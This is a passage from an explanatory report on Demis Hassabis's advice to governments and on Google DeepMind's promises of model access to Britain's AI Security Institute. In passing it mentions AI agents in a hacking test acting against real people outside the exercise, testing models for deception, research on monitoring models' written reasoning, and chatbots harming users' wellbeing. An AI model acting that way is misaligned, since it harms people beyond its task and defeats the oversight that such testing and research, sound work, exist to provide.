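His contact with prime ministers has been less formal still. On 24 May 2023 he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Rishi Sunak at Downing Street to discuss the risks of AI. The government published an account of the meeting, and the following month the three companies promised it early access to their models. In September 2026 Hassabis attended a summit on AI that King Charles held in Scotland. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that the summit produced no commitments. None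 of these occasions gave him a government role.

Hassabis also became a CBE (Commander of the Order of the British Empire) in the 2018 New Year Honours "for services to science and technology", and received a knighthood in March 2024 "for services to artificial intelligence". The honours give him a title and some prestige, but no office, power or right to be consulted.

### What he asked of governments in 2026

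Hassabis's most detailed policy proposal was for the United States. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 while he was still chief executive, he called on the country to set up a standards body to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. He did not mention Britain or its AI Security Institute (AISI), which already tested such models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival laboratories and European officials.

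He based the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money. Independent technical experts would make up most of the board, according to Axios. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for attempts to deceive people and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, laboratories could release a model in the American market only if it passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

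Hassabis may have started with the United States because its market is so large that its rules would affect models everywhere. He hoped other countries would then agree on shared standards. Amodei had proposed a stricter system, in which a government agency could block unsafe models.

In Britain, Hassabis has supported a government initiative but has not published a plan of his own. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, spoke to him and Amodei on 28 November 2026. Two days later, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He called for an international agreement in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under the agreement, people could step in when AI goes wrong, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee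 on AI, which he will chair.

Hassabis shared the statement online the same day. According to *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he called human oversight essential, along with safety standards that adapt as the technology changes, and wrote that he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance. He endorsed the statement in general terms but did not commit Google to anything, and as chair he may not have been in a position to.

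### Does his advice serve Google?

A company leader who advises governments could steer them towards rules that suit his company, and the July proposal gives some grounds for that worry. The laboratories would provide most of the funding for the body that tests them and help develop its first tests. Google could afford the testing more easily than a smaller rival. The rules would also cover open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Gemini.

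But self-interest explains only part of the plan, which would let the new body keep a Google model off the American market and perhaps slow Google's work on the next one. Most start-ups would be exempt, because the plan excludes models below the frontier. Hassabis also wants the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret from the laboratories, which would remove much of the conflict of interest. The proposal gives no date for this, and if the body still depended on the companies for its tests when passing became compulsory, it would be a weak check on them.

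In a white paper in March 2023, the government decided against new AI legislation for the time being. That May, Sunak met the heads of three companies at Downing Street, and 19 days later he announced that they would voluntarily open their models to the government. The meeting cannot have caused the decision not to legislate, but it may have made that decision easier to keep.

The best argument for consulting Hassabis is that he knows things the government cannot easily find out for itself. Burnham asked him and Amodei what they were seeing in their own research, and few people outside the laboratories could have answered. The Royal Free case also suggests that public bodies get into trouble when they know too little about the technology they use, but that is more of an argument for the government employing its own experts than for relying on the supplier. The government now has such experts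 at AISI, which gave Burnham its own briefing on the risks and published it as a letter.

Burnham also asked the two men what governments should be doing. Their knowledge helps less with this question and their interests matter more, so he also needs to hear from people without a commercial interest. The same problem will arise with the international standards AISI is preparing. Burnham has asked AI companies to work with AISI on these, so Google DeepMind may help write standards for its own models.

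Outsiders can't easily judge how much influence Hassabis has had. Departments normally publish a quarterly list of ministers' meetings, with a name, a date and a few words about the purpose of each. Downing Street gave more detail about the conversation of 28 November, including what Burnham had asked, but did not disclose what Hassabis answered. There is no documented case of his advice bending a British rule in Google's favour, but such sparse records would probably not reveal one.

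## What has DeepMind promised the government, and what has it delivered?

Google DeepMind's first public promise of access came on 12 June 2023, soon after the Downing Street meeting. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He hoped this would lead to better tests and a better understanding of what the models could do.

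The companies had a lot of leeway because the promise was for early "or" priority access. Early access presumably means access before public release, but priority access could just mean that government researchers get to use a model ahead of other customers when it is already on sale. Sunak did not say which models the promise covered or how many days the testers would get. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

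He also left open how much access testers would get, which matters as much as the timing. With the most limited access, testers use the same product as everyone else, with the same filters. If the company switches off the safeguards, testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around them, and they may well learn more in a week than they would in a month with the ordinary product. The company could go further and let testers retrain the model or examine its internal workings.

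### Bletchley and Seoul

The government launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. World leaders and AI companies, including Google and Google DeepMind, supported a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gives the main point, that models should be tested for dangerous abilities "before and after" companies deploy them. The government presented this as a move away from leaving companies to judge safety alone. But no company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

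The statement also gave governments a role in ensuring that outsiders test models "developed within their countries". Gemini's developers work in both London and California, so either the British or the US government could regard the other as responsible.

In a May 2024 progress report, AISI said it had tested a frontier model before deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini, but that does not show whether AISI had them before the public did.

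On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies made promises about openness. According to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models. A company could therefore comply by saying that no government had been involved, but it had to give an answer. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* notes that, despite the wider promise of transparency, companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They were still expected to share more detail with trusted bodies, including their "home governments", which for Google would most naturally mean the US government.

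### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Within days it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model was ready for full production.

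Google published a short model card, a document describing the model and its testing, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific tests, in which it had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them, and would not tell journalists whether AISI was one of them.

In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis signed by about 60 parliamentarians, a number that has since grown to 63. The signatories included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asks Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and say who tested each model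 and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its promises. In a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), it said that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company then told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after its release on 25 March.

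The parliamentarians were a little unfair about Google's documentation. They complained of a "minimal" model card but did not mention the 17 pages that Google had added four months before they published their letter. The Seoul commitments also set no deadline for a report. If Doshi was right that Google had run its own tests before deployment, Google could argue that it had kept its promise to test, since the companies had promised to involve independent evaluators only "as appropriate".

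Their complaint about AISI was stronger than they seem to have known. Google had promised to explain what part governments played in its testing, but for months it would not answer a simple question about their role. Its eventual answer showed that millions of people had the model before the British government's testers did, which is hard to describe as early access. It could count as priority access if AISI received something the public did not, such as a version without safeguards, but Google did not say so.

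TIME noted similar lapses at other companies. xAI had published no safety report for its Grok 4 model, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for a research tool. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the campaign had picked Google partly because its laboratory was nearby.

### The memorandum of December 2025

On 11 December, less than four months after the letter, DSIT published a new agreement with the company. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) has three sections, on public services, science and security, and some of its promises are much firmer than others.

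The section on public services makes the weakest commitments. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will "explore" an offer called Gemini for Government, which the government hoped would automate routine work for civil servants. Google DeepMind "may" lend engineers to departments and to the Incubator for AI, the government's team of software developers. The company will also "seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. It could do all of this in good faith without producing anything that a school or department uses.

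British researchers "will receive priority access" to several of the company's scientific tools. AlphaGenome helps them interpret DNA, AlphaEvolve designs algorithms, WeatherNext forecasts the weather, and AI co-scientist suggests hypotheses and research plans. The promise is definite, but the two sides had not decided what priority meant. In its press release *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, DSIT said that it and the company would "now work together to determine priority access".

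The parties also agreed to support automated laboratories in Britain, but the memorandum gives no date for one. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) said separately, in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government*, that Google DeepMind would establish its first automated laboratory in the country in 2026. Robots directed by Gemini would make and examine hundreds of materials a day, supervised by a team of researchers. One aim is to find materials that carry electricity without resistance, called superconductors, at ordinary temperatures and pressures.

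The security section matters most to AISI. Google DeepMind is to give it "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange information on AI capabilities, including signs that progress is accelerating. It will also work with the government to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems. "Technical" suggests deeper access than an ordinary user's account provides. But the 2023 wording was "early or priority", and the new wording omits "early". The omission may be innocent, since AISI and the company already had testing arrangements, but Google could now give AISI a model on the day of its public release and still fit the wording.

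The memorandum is voluntary and "not legally binding", and it creates no financial commitments. It lasts 36 months from the last signature, so it should run until about December 2028. Taking part is not meant to affect Google's chances when it competes for government contracts. That is a sensible precaution, because Google had already agreed in the summer of 2025 to help modernise government computer systems, and Gemini for Government could become another product to sell.

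The government's counterparty in the memorandum is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, which the document calls "Google DeepMind". Hassabis signed as chief executive, a post he left in August 2026. A contract with Google LLC would bind the company whose management in California decides when to release Gemini. The memorandum is not a contract, so the government would have to ask that management to honour a promise Hassabis made before he left.

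### Joint research with AISI

AISI and Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum at the same time. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes three topics.

The first is how to monitor a model's written reasoning, which Google DeepMind's safety researchers were already studying. The method works only if the written reasoning reflects the process that produces the answer. Researchers from AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked together on a paper describing such monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity".

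The second topic is "socioaffective misalignment", where a model follows its instructions correctly but harms people's wellbeing. A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking all night might be an example. For the third, the researchers will simulate real work tasks and have experts score them. They will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity, to help predict how AI will affect jobs in the long run.

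AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the work on reasoning and the economy, and leaves out the research on wellbeing. It calls the listed areas "initial", so the omission may mean little, but the wellbeing research would be the most awkward for a company with such a widely used chatbot.

Under this agreement the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas, from which AISI could learn things it would never learn from testing a finished product. The agreement also makes AISI more dependent on Google's goodwill. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result about Gemini may be criticising the work of a colleague's co-author, and Google could withdraw from the research as easily as from the testing. AISI could reduce these risks by keeping its testers apart from the staff who do the joint research and by publishing test results on a fixed schedule.

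### Delivery by December 2026

It is unclear whether the automated laboratory has opened. In an undated job advertisement, Google DeepMind said that it "is establishing" a Materials Discovery Laboratory, which appears to be the one it promised. By its own timetable, the company has until the end of December to open it.

The best evidence on public services comes from two projects that may be useful but began before the memorandum, so they can't be credited to it. The Incubator for AI was already trying out Extract, a tool that uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data. In a post, Hassabis and colleagues said Extract would take 40 seconds to do a job that can take a person two hours. They also described a pilot in Northern Ireland in which Gemini saved teachers "an average of 10 hours per week", though a photo caption in the same post gives the figure as "up to 10 hours",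 a much weaker claim.

Google's record on testing improved after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given early access to bodies including AISI. It did not say how long AISI had the model or what AISI found. Google DeepMind also published a report on the most severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro, such as help with biological and chemical weapons.

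AISI's role in testing Gemini 4 is unconfirmed. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google first gave the model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. That is much more than Google published when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. But private firms also do such testing, so the report does not show that AISI took part before the release.

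At the time, AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after, during one of its hacking tests, AI agents with internet access acted against real people outside the exercise. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most of its work only in the week that Google's partners received Gemini 4. It could still have run safer tests, such as those it ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment before that model's public release.

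| Promise | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early or priority access to models (2023) | AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro after release. Google reported early access for Gemini 3. Gemini 4 is unconfirmed. |
| Explain governments' part in testing (2024) | Google confirmed AISI's role in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro five months after release. |
| Automated laboratory in 2026 | Google DeepMind has advertised for staff. Its opening is unconfirmed. |
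| Priority access to science tools (2025) | The parties left the terms to be settled later. |
| Explore Gemini for Government and seek to develop a curriculum version (2025) | Use of either is unconfirmed. Extract and the Northern Ireland pilot came earlier. |
| Joint research with AISI (2025) | The parties have named topics. The joint paper on monitoring reasoning came earlier. |

### Should the law require access?

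Voluntary access has worked well with some companies. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release, according to the think tank CEPA. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. No British law obliged Anthropic to share the model, and a law about products on sale in Britain might not have covered Mythos, because Anthropic was not selling it to the public.

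A legal duty could also make AISI's access worse. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra with the filters against hacking turned off, which takes trust and some work by the company's engineers. A company that resented the duty might provide only what the law required. It might also release its models later in Britain than elsewhere, and British users would notice the delay long before any gain in safety.

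However, the successes come from companies that chose to cooperate, so they are a poor guide to what a reluctant company would do. Google suffered no penalty for giving AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Competition also discourages companies from waiting for AISI, because those that do lose time to rivals that don't. Requiring every company to wait would remove that disadvantage. Sunak told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but the pledge he announced let them decide when others could test their models.

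During the 2024 election campaign, Labour's Peter Kyle said he would "require" the leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He then became technology secretary, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI legislation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. In December 2025 his successor, Liz Kendall, signed the voluntary memorandum with Google.

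The disagreement depends largely on whether a law would replace the current cooperation or set a minimum for it. A narrow law could set a minimum by requiring any company offering a frontier model in Britain to give AISI access a fixed number of days before general release, and to state publicly whether AISI had tested it. AISI would not need the power to block a release. Google would have broken such a law with Gemini 2.5 Pro, regardless of what it meant by "experimental", while OpenAI and Anthropic could have continued to give AISI more than the minimum.

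AISI's capacity is the most serious practical difficulty. If the law had required AISI to finish its tests before a release, its pause in 2026 could have delayed releases for weeks, or ministers would have had to waive the rule just when hacking risks were rising. Parliament could avoid this by requiring companies to give AISI access for a set period, whether or not it was ready to use it.

The government could also use its buying power without waiting for legislation. The memorandum prevents it from favouring or penalising Google for taking part, but a department could still require every supplier of a frontier model to have given AISI early access. Google would then have a commercial reason to cooperate, because it couldn't otherwise sell Gemini for Government to that department.
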